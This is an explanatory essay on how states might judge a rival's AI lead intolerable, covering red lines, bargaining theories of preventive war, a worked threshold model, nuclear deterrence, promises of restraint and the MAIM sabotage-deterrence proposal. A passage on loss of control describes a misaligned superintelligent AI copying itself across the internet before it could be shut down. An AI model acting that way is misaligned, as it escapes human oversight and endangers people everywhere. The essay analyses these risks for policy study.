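# How States Might Judge That a Rival's Lead in AI Has Become Intolerable

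## What counts as an intolerable lead in AI

A lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is intolerable when a rival state would rather run grave risks to stop it than live with it. The idea extends an old worry about international politics, that a state which expects to be weaker later may choose to fight now. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that analysts since Thucydides have counted uneven growth between states among the causes of war. The worry applies to AI because some writers expect the first country to build the most advanced systems to dominate all the others.

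American companies have the most capable models today, and Chinese companies are some months behind. Either government could still fear falling behind. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), for example, urges the US government to rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from building human-level AI.

### The terms

A lead is how far one state's AI is ahead of another's, measured in months, computing power or what the systems can do. If an American laboratory finished a model in January that no Chinese laboratory could match until July, the American lead would be six months. A threshold is a level of some indicator at which a state would change its behaviour, whether or not it has announced that level. For example, a government might decide, without its rival knowing, to start planning sabotage once the rival's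 largest data centre passes a certain size.

A red line is a threshold that a state announces to its rival together with a threat. *Crossing the Red Line*, an article on the international law of such threats, gives two well-known cases. President Obama threatened to retaliate if Syria used chemical weapons in its civil war, and Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu drew a line across a chart at the United Nations to mark the stage of uranium enrichment that Iran must not pass. The Israeli security institute INSS (2022) describes a red line as marking a step that the defending side regards as a game changer. The political scientist Daniel Altman (2015) treats red lines as a way to deter the fait accompli, a gain that one side takes without waiting for the other to concede it. This fits AI fairly well, because a threat over a model is much less useful once the rival has finished training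 it.

A state acts preventively when it tries to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, for example by wrecking a chip factory because of what the chips might make possible in five years. Pre-emptive action responds to an attack that the state believes is imminent, as when it bombs missile launchers because it thinks they are about to fire. Writers on AI often confuse the two. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a trailing state that might "preemptively hobble" its adversary's AI, though this would be preventive. Most action that a lead in AI could provoke would be preventive, because the danger lies in what the rival may be able to do later.

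Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, so that one system could draft a contract, debug a program and plan a supply route. CNAS defines it as human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks, while Rendall and colleagues require it to match the most competent humans on most tasks. A government that planned to act when its rival achieved AGI would have to choose a definition, since AI might meet the weaker one years before the stricter one. Rendall and colleagues add that a few people think AGI has already arrived. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, such as a system that could do decades of human weapons research in weeks.

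A decisive strategic advantage is a superiority so great that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. Pimpale writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a state would have such an advantage if it could disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. It is far from clear that AI could make this possible. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which requires meeting several demanding technical conditions at once. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argued similarly on the 80,000 Hours podcast, calling nuclear deterrence a key check on even very powerful technological states. If he is right, a nuclear-armed state could be years behind in AI and still have little reason to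 fear for its survival.

### Two things to be afraid of

A trailing state might fear that its rival will control a dominant AI and use it. Patell and Guest call the worst form of this "trampling", where the leading state exploits its advantage to undermine another country's survival. In a milder form, the rival could win every dispute over territory and trade without attacking, because everyone knows it would win a fight.

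The other fear is that the rival will lose control of its AI. Rendall and colleagues explain how this could happen without malice from any person or from the AI itself. Developers train a system by rewarding behaviour they like, and cannot be sure which goals the training has produced. A superintelligent system with slightly wrong goals might harm people as a by-product, for instance by consuming resources they need. It could also copy itself across the internet before anyone shut it down, so national borders would not protect other states.

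*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the paper that proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a deterrence regime in which rivals sabotage any bid for AI dominance, describes both fears. Fear of dominance depends on what the rival intends, so a believable promise of restraint could in principle ease it, as could catching up. Neither would do much to ease fear of lost control, because a government with good intentions can still lose control of an AI system, and a trailing state that rushes to catch up creates a second dangerous project. Fear of lost control also extends to allies. Japan has little reason to fear domination by the United States, but a runaway American system would endanger Japan as well as China. It would also endanger the United States, so the two rivals have at least one interest in common.

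Fear of dominance is probably more likely than fear of rogue AI to move a government soon, because it does not require superintelligence. A much narrower system that could find submarines would be enough. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers who have never seen a superintelligent machine to dismiss the idea as science fiction. They think this complacency may lead states to underestimate the risk of rogue AI, but may also make preventive war less likely.

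### Inputs, capabilities and economic effects

To act on either fear a government needs something to watch, and the candidates fall into three families.

The inputs to AI include chips, data centres, and training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. A state might set its threshold at a rival having ten times its own computing power. Pruet and colleagues ask whether a nation with that advantage could make scientific discoveries decisively faster than its adversary, and they leave the question open. They also doubt that total computing power is the right measure, because computing scattered among private firms may be of little help in a crisis. They therefore propose a second measure, the time between a government's decision to harness computing for national purposes and having that capacity running.

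Inputs are attractive as thresholds because they appear before the finished system does, but they are also ordinary civilian property. Global Times' *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, a polemical reply in Chinese state media to the CNAS report, warned that the global digital order would collapse once any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids could count as a "strategic threat". The article does identify a real difficulty with such thresholds, since a data centre that trains a dangerous model may look from outside like one that serves a bank.

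Capabilities are what the systems can do, such as breaking into well-defended networks, carrying out AI research without people, or finding a state's hidden nuclear forces. Submarines are the clearest example. According to Pruet and colleagues, three NATO countries and Russia rely on hard-to-detect missile submarines as a central part of their deterrence. A submarine's metal hull disturbs the magnetic field around it. Superconducting sensors are exceptionally sensitive to such disturbances, but they would be far easier to deploy at sea if they worked at higher temperatures. AI has begun to show promise in the search for materials that would allow this, though no breakthrough has been confirmed. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster than before. A decade later, the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the earlier pace.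 The last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines would not yet have made its first deployment, but detection science would already be fifty years ahead of what planners had expected by the end of its service life.

The tenfold figure is an illustrative assumption, and the other side would respond. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes how AI could help the side that is hiding as much as the side that is searching. For example, underwater drones could act as decoys by imitating a missile submarine's signature. On this view, a decisive lead in the contest might be brief and hard for either side to recognise while it lasted.

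Automated AI research differs from the other capabilities because it would produce them. If AI systems could build better AI systems, which could then build better ones still, progress might keep accelerating in what writers call an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues generally find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless. They make an exception for a state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage, and they think such a state would be especially likely to risk war if the rival's leading systems were evidently in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

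A state might set the threshold by AI's effects on economic growth and industrial output, for example when a rival's economy starts to double every few years. Pruet and colleagues cite a model by the research institute Epoch AI in which world productivity doubles in three years, assuming that AGI needs a training run only 2,500 times larger than the largest so far. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, published by AI Frontiers, better explains why growth should alarm a defence ministry. It argues that by the mid-2030s, AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and manufacturing military hardware to a tenth. The leading state could then quickly build what it needed for a disarming nuclear strike, and a state with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures in time.

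Economic thresholds may be crossed too late, the opposite fault to thresholds based on inputs. The Modern War Institute essay cites political scientist Jeffrey Ding's finding that technologies with broad uses, like electricity, took years or decades to spread through economies. CNAS argues that AGI, too, would yield wealth or power only once its owner had applied it to particular valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives. By the time the growth figures were convincing, a trailing state might have lost its chance to take preventive action.

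### How far behind, or what they can do

A threshold in any of the three families can be relative or absolute. A state might set a relative threshold, such as that a rival must not get more than a year ahead, or an absolute one, such as that a rival must not be able to find its submarines. The absolute threshold would hold even if both states reached that ability on the same day. Netanyahu's line on Iranian enrichment was absolute because it was a stage that Iran must not pass, regardless of anyone else's programme.

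A trailing state can close a relative gap by speeding up its own work, stealing the rival's, or slowing the rival down. Speeding up does not remove an absolute danger, though it may help the state build a defence, such as quieter submarines. Fear of losing control of AI leads almost by definition to an absolute line, because a runaway system is dangerous whoever is in second place. Fear of a rival's dominance can lead to a relative or an absolute line.

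A relative gap can also become an absolute danger. In the AI Frontiers argument, for example, the leader's cheaper factories matter because the other side cannot respond in time. How easily this happens depends on whether AI progress is gradual or abrupt. Pruet and colleagues consider a state that is permanently behind and must choose between attacking its rival's AI and waiting. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the trailing state loses by attacking and suffers nothing unbearable by waiting. If they arrive in an abrupt jump that gives the leader a decisive advantage, waiting may be worse than a war. The same six-month lead could therefore be a nuisance if progress is gradual and a reason to fight if it is abrupt, and nobody can yet say with confidence which to expect.

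### Mistaking the lead

A government acts on the lead it believes a rival has. Patell and Guest stress that American AI might never be able to shift the balance of power dramatically, but that the risk of extreme preventive action could still rise if adversaries perceived a severe enough threat. A government can also misjudge who holds the lead. According to research that Patell and Guest quote, Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power after its program AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go. Beijing might therefore feel threatened by a system that Washington controlled much less than Beijing supposed.

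States can also make the opposite mistake and miss a real lead. In 1949, American and British weather aircraft carrying paper filters picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet atomic test. Even then, according to the Modern War Institute essay, some senior officials in Washington would not believe their monopoly was over until they had seen further intelligence. The essay also cites the launch of Sputnik in 1957 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap and capable models as evidence that rivals get surprised. Superintelligence would not leave radioactive fallout as a nuclear test does. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and Pruet and colleagues add that it may be essentially impossible for an adversary to detect from outside a discovery made in a small data centre.

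Even good measurements, such as an accurate count of a rival's chips, would not show what the rival intends. Lebovic (2016), writing about American attempts to set red lines for Iran, argued that policymakers use metrics that are bound to mislead them when the problem centres on intent.

It is harder to say whether uncertainty makes an attack more or less likely. Patell and Guest think it can help. An adversary may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to harm others, and each doubt reduces the reassurance the adversary needs. Pruet and colleagues warn that not knowing whether an opponent's advantage is imminent makes preventive war look attractive, whereas a state that believes it has time to respond can wait. Both could be right, because doubt probably calms people when the advantage is a distant possibility but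 not when it could arrive next month.

### Where the evidence comes from

No government is publicly known to have judged a rival's lead in AI intolerable and used force over it, so the evidence on what would count as intolerable is indirect. Theories of war explain why a rising state struggles to promise that it will not exploit its future strength, but they were developed for armies and economies. Strategists have proposed rules of deterrence for AI that no government has tested in a crisis. Measurements of computing power, capability and growth can track a lead but cannot show when a government would find it intolerable. Attacks on nuclear programmes and the numerical limits and warning systems of the Cold War involved real decisions about a different technology. Governments' responses to rivals' AI since 2022 are more relevant, though they have stopped short of force.

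Researchers also use game models, exercises and surveys to study the question about AI directly, but the people taking part will not have to live with a war that follows from their choices. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, describes the "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants receive an invented national crisis and work through it with someone playing the National Security Advisor. Participants can explain their reasoning at length, which real governments seldom do.

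## Theory of war under shifting power

War destroys lives and money that both sides could have kept, and most wars end in a settlement anyway. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why two governments that can foresee this do not settle without fighting. Much of the later theory about attacks on rising rivals starts from his answer.

### Deals that both sides would prefer to war

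Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 to each of them, such as control of a shipping route. Each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose 0.2 from the fighting whether it won or lost. War is then worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 to each state, so both would do better with any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 0.3, such as 50–50 or 65–35. The range of such divisions widens as the losses from fighting grow.

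Fearon gave two main reasons why states fail to reach these deals. First, a government knows more about its own strength and resolve than its rival does, and it has reason to bluff about both, so each side may hold out for more than the other will give. Second, the two sides may find a deal that suits them both now but have no way to make each other keep it later. He also considered disputes over things that cannot be divided, such as a throne, but thought that states could usually compensate each other in some other way.

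Bluffing and honest error are both serious problems with AI. Rendall and colleagues expect different governments to reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power, so two states might go to war, each believing it would probably win. They add that a cyberattack could already have crippled one side's forces without its knowledge. A state cannot easily correct such errors by showing what it can do, because if it proved that it could switch off a rival's radar, the rival would repair the flaw.

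### A promise that nobody can enforce

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explains how a large and rapid shift in power can make bargaining fail. Suppose Washington expects its AI to let it dictate terms to Beijing in two years. It can offer Beijing a generous deal now, but it will want to revise the deal once it is stronger, and no court can stop it. Beijing therefore has to judge the offer by what it would receive over the next two years plus the little it could keep afterwards. If the shift is big enough, even total concessions for two years will not make up for the later loss, and Beijing does better by fighting while it still has a fair chance of winning.

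Patell and Guest cite Powell's work as a standard example of how bargaining can fail even when both states have complete information. Beijing and Washington could agree exactly on how strong each is and will be, and still fight. A slower or smaller shift in power is much less dangerous because the two sides can adjust their terms gradually.

### Attacking on suspicion

Powell treats the shift in power as given, like economic growth. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, objected that most large and rapid shifts result from a decision, such as one to build nuclear weapons. If the other side can see that decision being made, it can threaten to attack, and the threat should prevent both the weapons and the war. But a state that can arm in secret may hope to finish a weapon before its rival finds out, and the rival, knowing this, may attack before it has good evidence.

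Such an attack can easily hit a state that is not arming. Debs and Monteiro found that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely its target is to be innocent, roughly because the threat of war has already deterred most states that would otherwise arm. They illustrated this with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

Debs and Monteiro's argument depends on whether rivals can see an investment, and AI development is only partly visible. A satellite can photograph a large data centre, but not a better training method. AI also differs from a bomb programme in that companies do most of the work for commercial reasons, so threatening a government may not stop the investment even when everyone can see it. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposed regime of deterrence by sabotage, works only if rivals notice a bid for dominance in time to disrupt it. Debs and Monteiro's theory relies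 on the same logic when it explains how the threat of war can deter a visible investment and so keep the peace.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about what uncertainty implies for the pace of AI. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long, uncertain period before AGI in which states can misjudge each other's abilities and intentions, and she suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Brundage replies in effect that speed is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Theories of war partly support both views. Transparency should help for the reason Debs and Monteiro give, but Powell's argument implies that speed should hurt, and it is unclear whether a race can become more transparent as it gets faster.

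### A worked threshold

A small model shows how these ideas combine to produce a threshold. The numbers are an illustration, and nobody has measured them.

A worried state and its rival dispute a stake worth 1 in every period. The worried state values a benefit next period at d = 0.9 times the same benefit now. If the two fight, the winner keeps the stake for good. The rival's chance of winning is p1 = 0.5 today and will rise to p2 = 0.9 next period if the rival's AI shifts the balance of power. The worried state puts the probability of that shift at q. The loss from war is c, measured as a share of the value of owning the whole stake forever.

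War now is worth the chance of winning minus the cost:

1 − p1 − c

Peace is worth at most:

(1 − d) + d[q · max(0, 1 − p2 − c) + (1 − q)(1 − p1 − c)]

The first term is the best offer the rival can make today, the whole stake for one period. It is worth only 0.1 because one period is a tenth of the weighted future. The terms in square brackets are what the worried state can expect afterwards, when the rival will concede no more than the state could gain by fighting. If the shift was real, this is 1 − p2 − c, or 0 if that number is negative, because a state with nothing to gain from fighting can give up the stake and avoid war. If the shift was a false alarm, the state can still get what it could have won at the start.

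If c = 0.2, war now is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Peace is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37 if the state is certain that the shift is a false alarm, but only 0.1 if it is certain that the shift is real. War becomes the better choice when q, the probability that the shift is real, exceeds 0.26. A state that thought there was a 30 percent chance of a real shift would therefore attack, even though it believed that the alarm was probably false.

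| Cost of war (c) | Value of war now | War is better when q is above | What this could mean between nuclear-armed rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.15 | An attack that the leader expects to be quick and to go largely unanswered |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.26 | A serious conventional war that the leader expects to stay conventional |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.44 | A conventional war with a substantial danger of nuclear use |
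| 0.4 | 0.1 | Never | A war so likely to become nuclear that giving in later is no worse |
| 0.4, if defeat can cost more than the whole stake | 0.1 | 0.25 | The same war, for a leader who expects the stronger rival to destroy the state |

When c is lowest, a small suspicion is enough for the leader to act. At c = 0.2 the leader needs rather better evidence, and at c = 0.3 close to even odds. A leader who foresees some chance of nuclear use would therefore wait much longer than one who does not, and might wait until it was too late to act. Nuclear weapons do little to deter a leader who is confident that the rival will not use them over, say, a wrecked data centre, which is why it is dangerous to believe that escalation is easy to control.

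At c = 0.4, even a leader who was certain that the rival was about to become dominant would gain nothing by attacking. This result depends on the state being able to give in. A Chinese government that expected to lose an argument over Taiwan could accept the loss and survive, but one that expected to be destroyed could not save itself by conceding. We can represent this fear by allowing the value of the future to fall below 0. A real shift would then leave the state with 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, and there would now be a threshold for attacking, at 0.25, almost the same as for the conventional war at c = 0.2. In a full nuclear exchange c would probably be far higher than 0.4, so the state would attack only if the alternative it feared were correspondingly terrible.

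The two fears are easily confused. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, considers whether China would expect to be "near-totally disempowered" if the United States alone had superintelligence. It counts China as disempowered if either the Communist Party has lost power or China is no longer a great power. China could lose its great-power status and still be a safe and fairly rich country, but its leaders might consider the fall of the Party worse than any loss of territory or influence. In the model, this difference determines whether a state never attacks or attacks at one chance in four.

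The pace of the shift matters at least as much as the cost of war. Suppose a period is one year and c is 0.2. If the shift would arrive in about five weeks, the rival has almost nothing to offer before then, and the threshold falls from 0.26 to about 0.02. If it would take three years, the threshold rises to 0.87. If it would take four, the rival can offer enough in the meantime to make war pointless even if the shift is certain. An intelligence explosion would be dangerous partly because it leaves the rival so little time to buy off the state that is falling behind.

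The size of the shift matters too. With c still at 0.2 and a year's warning, a rival whose chance of victory will rise to only 0.6 would provoke an attack only if the worried state were at least 78 percent sure. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* gives a reason to expect modest shifts. It argues that war is so competitive, and decisive victory over a great power so hard, that even a perfect intelligence would struggle to win easily, and that moving first brings smaller advantages than people assume. IAPS similarly stresses that superintelligence has no single finishing line. If China were always just behind, a week's lead would not make the United States supreme.

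The model has at least one important limitation. It assumes that war settles the dispute permanently, but an attack on a rival's AI might only delay its development.

### When an attack is most likely

Burdette and Demelash (2025) studied the problem directly for AI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (RAND's version is titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*). They set out a framework of four variables and apply it to three scenarios in which the pressure for preventive action might lead to an attack. Jack Clark (2025) quotes the variables in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his AI research newsletter.

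The expected shift in power comes first. The risk is greater if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and greater still if they think change will be rapid and whoever gets AGI first will keep the benefits. AI that spreads slowly through an economy and its armed forces is less frightening because a state that is behind has time to catch up. This agrees with Powell's theory and with the arithmetic above.

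A state's decision to attack also depends on how well the attack would work. Destroying one enormous data centre could do a lot of damage to a programme that depended on it, but much less to a programme spread over twenty sites. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres for this reason, at least if AGI requires vast computing power. Researchers who have found a better way to train a model will also still know it after losing the building. An attack that delays them by six months may persuade their government to spend more.

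The harms of attacking include lost lives and equipment, the rival's retaliation, and the danger of a general war. Attacking is rational only if the expected war is less bad than the future it is supposed to prevent. Covert methods may seem to reduce these harms. Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that a large strike would be obvious but sabotage, assassination or a cyberattack might not be, which weakens the threat of punishment.

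The remaining variable is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Burdette and Demelash also include the fear that a stronger rival will make excessive demands without fighting. The United States could easily defeat Canada, yet Canada has not tried to prevent American growth by force. The balance of power alone therefore does not explain preventive war, because a state must also expect its rival to misuse that power.

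War would require all four conditions to be bad at once. Leaders might "roll the iron dice", in the phrase Clark quotes from the study, if they believed both that AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on destroying them and that force could prevent this without a ruinous general war. These beliefs are hard to reconcile, since a rival that hostile would presumably hit back hard. This is consistent with Burdette and Demelash's judgment that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

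They also conclude that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, so the aggressor might be the leader. The illustrative model gives one reason to take this seriously. Suppose the worried state already has powerful AI, so its rival would win a war with probability only 0.1 today but 0.5 after catching up. The shift is as large as before, but when war costs 0.2, the leader's threshold for attack is 0.08, compared with 0.26 for the trailing state. When war costs 0.4, the leader's threshold is 0.14, while the trailing state would not attack at all. The leader has more to gain from fighting now because it would probably win, and its weaker rival can offer less that the leader could not take by force.

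By this logic, Washington might be more tempted to attack a Chinese project that was about to end the American monopoly than Beijing would be to attack an American project, although much of the debate imagines a Chinese attack. CNAS's advice that the US government should rehearse intervention against a Chinese AGI effort fits the case of an American attack. The calculation assumes that war would harm both sides equally, but a nuclear-armed China could threaten more damage than an American government would accept, even one with much better AI.

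Patell and Guest place Burdette and Demelash at the low end of a range of opinion on how likely preventive conflict is, and the proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction at the high end. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is closer to the high end, at least for anyone who thinks superintelligence would give a decisive advantage. The paper argues that if this belief justifies an American race, it also gives America's adversaries a reason to fight. The race would avoid a serious risk of great-power war only if the adversaries did not know how important superintelligence was, if the United States could develop it in secret, or if the adversaries thought they could win the race themselves. The paper considers secrecy likely to be impossible at the necessary scale. A close race would reassure the adversaries that they could plausibly win, but then the United States might lose.

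If policymakers dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, as Rendall and colleagues expect, leaders' q will stay low even if the true probability is high. Despite their doubts about preventive war, Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis that began over something else. They also note the view that espionage would make any AI advantage short-lived. This would ease a trailing state's fear of permanent defeat but might convince a leading state that it had to act quickly.

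### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect the loser

Thirty years after his article on bargaining, Fearon wrote a chapter on AI for the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Like Winter-Levy, he expects nuclear deterrence to survive AGI, and he intends his argument to cover superintelligence too.

Fearon's argument begins with the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that a state with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and 2 percent of China's, and its economy is tiny by comparison, yet neither power could safely invade it. In earlier centuries such a country would have been helpless without a strong ally. Economic growth used to give a state military power over its neighbours, but even spectacular growth from AI would not let it march into a nuclear-armed rival's capital.

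Fearon compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side can win even if its opponent cares more about the outcome. Nuclear powers can still go to war, but he compares these wars to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear escalation. The side that cares more can therefore win even if it is weaker on the battlefield. By this reasoning, superior drones would not decide a conflict over Taiwan if one side was willing to run greater risks for it.

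To escape this, the leading state would need AI that could disarm its rival in a first strike or block almost every nuclear weapon fired back. Fearon thinks neither is likely. A disarming strike has to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stocks at the same moment. This would take thousands of uncertain steps, each relying on equipment that can fail, and nobody can rehearse the operation against the real target. He does not see how AI could even reliably estimate the probability of success. The defender can make the task harder by using decoys or moving its forces at random. Fearon also cites Edward Geist's argument that combining the data from so many sensors may be computationally intractable, even for quantum computers.

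Fearon doubts that a cyberattack on the rival's command systems would avoid these difficulties, because states already isolate such systems from outside networks to a considerable degree and could do so much more thoroughly. An attack would also disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems recovered.

A perfect defence would be even harder to achieve. A state facing one could use missiles that change course unpredictably, or stop relying on missiles. Russia has worked on Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently partly because of concern about American missile defences. A desperate state could smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Fearon reports a suggestion that if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China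 could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine-hunters could not reach them.

People who expect a decisive advantage can always imagine an AI that defeats these measures too, for example by detecting every smuggled bomb or manipulating the officers who control the missiles. Fearon objects that if AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, the only policy that makes sense is to destroy all AI research everywhere immediately. He looks instead for limits that should hold for any intelligence. For instance, if a general chooses a route by flipping a coin in private, no one can predict the choice before the order goes out. This is a reasonable way to limit speculation, but it cannot rule out that a superintelligence would find a trick Fearon has missed.

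Fearon's case is less reassuring about timing than about the final outcome. He accepts that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against a rival that had not changed its forces, but he expects the rival to adapt. Yet relocating submarines or designing a new torpedo can take years. If AI improved the attacker's abilities in months, the defender might be vulnerable for a time, and some remedies, such as hiding bombs in foreign cities, would themselves be terrifying. Fearon acknowledges that efforts to restore deterrence could be dangerous. He guesses that a leader would still be unlikely to launch a planned first strike, and he worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike.

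In the threshold model, his argument means that p2 would barely rise where a state's survival is at stake and that c would stay very high, so preventive war would almost never make sense. But leaders would hold back for this reason only if they believed the argument. Mueller observes that fear of an approaching disarming strike could lead a state to act preventively even if such a strike were technically infeasible, and Brundage warns that such a state might feel an "imperative to strike first".

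### Promising not to use the advantage

If the problem is that a rising state cannot credibly promise restraint, one response is to look for ways it could. Patell and Guest ask how the United States might convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI made it easy to do so. They argue that this would serve American interests, because a preventive war with a near-equal would be extremely damaging even if the United States won. They also point to a precedent in the Cold War, when the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to improve its chances of winning a nuclear war.

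They divide the possible measures into costly signals and foreclosure guarantees. A costly signal persuades because the sender loses something by sending it or would lose something by betraying it. A government that mobilises its troops in a crisis shows that it is willing to make sacrifices for its preferred outcome, and also improves its position to fight. A foreclosure guarantee is an action that would make it very hard or impossible for the United States to exploit its power. It is like removing a car's engine, whereas a costly signal is more like promising to pay a fine for driving the car.

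One kind of costly signal ties the sender's hands. For example, the American president could publicly declare that the United States would never use AI against another country's sovereignty, and would then lose face by breaking the promise. Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States gained by it. Other governments normally punish a government that breaks its word by refusing to cooperate with it, but this threat deters a government less if it no longer needs their cooperation.

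These doubts stem from what Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. A signal sent now has to influence a future government that may be in a completely different situation. A trillion-dollar fine seems enormous today but might be trivial after AI had multiplied the American economy. An aggressive government could therefore accept a large penalty, behave impeccably until it had a decisive advantage, and then attack. This is a case of Powell's commitment problem in which the gain from breaking the commitment is particularly tempting.

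They also describe a type-shift problem. Standard signalling theories treat a state's character as fixed, so restraint this year is also evidence about next year. But presidents leave office, and the same president may want different things once dominance becomes possible. Beijing could accept that the current American government was sincere and still expect a later one to be aggressive. Even an honest statement of current intentions cannot fully answer this worry. Foreclosure guarantees are therefore attractive in principle, because they would bind a future government even against its will.

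Patell and Guest consider practical measures including diplomacy, changes to war powers, rules on how officials may use AI inside government, writing respect for sovereignty into the specifications that govern a model's behaviour, and hardware that would prevent AI systems from having certain capabilities. Some of the more effective mechanisms would depend on technology that does not exist yet. Rendall and colleagues mention a related hope that AGI might help countries make binding commitments. That help might not come until after the most dangerous period.

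Patell and Guest concede that restraint would probably fail to reassure an adversary that was sure the United States would soon gain a decisive advantage and use it. An adversary with ordinary doubts would need less reassurance. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 70 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 70 percent chance that the United States would then get it, and a 70 percent chance that Washington would then exploit it. The combined probability is 34 percent, which is above the 26 percent threshold for a war costing 0.2. If American measures reduced only the last figure to 50 percent, the total would fall to just under 25 percent and Beijing would no longer attack. An adversary that expected the American advantage to be temporary would need even less reassurance, because the restraint would only have to last until that adversary caught up.

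This seems a better reply to uncertainty than to the pure commitment problem. Alternative proposals aim to prevent the dangerous advantage, either by keeping the two countries' AI roughly equal or by not building superintelligence at all. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines mutual restraint with assurance and resilience, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Mutual restraint would require less trust from Beijing than a promise from Washington alone, but each government would have to check that the other was complying.

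### The numbers in leaders' heads

In theory, a higher q, a larger p2 or a lower c makes an attack more likely. But the results are very sensitive to the values that a particular president or general secretary would use, and theory cannot supply those. In the model, the threshold for an attack is 0.44 when c is 0.3, but when c is 0.4 an attack is never worthwhile. No intelligence agency can measure another leader's view of the costs of war that finely.

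No experiment could settle the value of p2. Fearon would put it low for any attack on a nuclear power's homeland, and people who expect superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage would put it close to 1. A leader may hear both opinions from respectable advisers. The value of q depends on secret reports about the rival and on whether the leader believes that AGI is coming. Clark sees a trap for people who advise governments. Telling leaders how powerful AI may become could help them prepare, but by Burdette and Demelash's reasoning it could also make them more willing to attack.

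The cost c depends partly on values, such as how a leader weighs the regime's survival against citizens' lives, and also on a guess about how the rival would respond. Game theorists can work out what follows from different guesses, as Root (2026) does for a race to AGI in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, but someone still has to choose the payoffs.

Asking the leaders would not help much, because both sides have reasons to mislead. A trailing state has reason to exaggerate its fear and its readiness for war if it wants its rival to slow down, and to sound calm if it is planning an attack. A Chinese warning that an American lead had become intolerable could therefore be sincere or a bargaining move, and Washington would have to judge which from what Beijing was doing and what it had done in similar situations.

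## Deterrence proposals and the escalation ladder

A government that cannot know what its rival intends can still try to influence the rival by saying in advance how it would respond to a dangerous AI project. This is deterrence, which means making an action less attractive, usually by threatening to punish whoever takes it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known deterrence proposal for AI, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared.

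The idea of threatening data centres predates MAIM. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, begins with a 2023 article in TIME by Eliezer Yudkowsky. He called for an international moratorium on frontier AI development, with signatories willing to bomb a data centre in a country that defied it. MAIM requires no such agreement, because each state would act on its own against any project it feared.

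### Why a rival would intervene

The argument starts with automated AI research that could set off an intelligence explosion. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AI systems doing research without people, which he calls an intelligence recursion. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) distinguishes this from present practice, in which AI assists human researchers. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into one that no rival could close.

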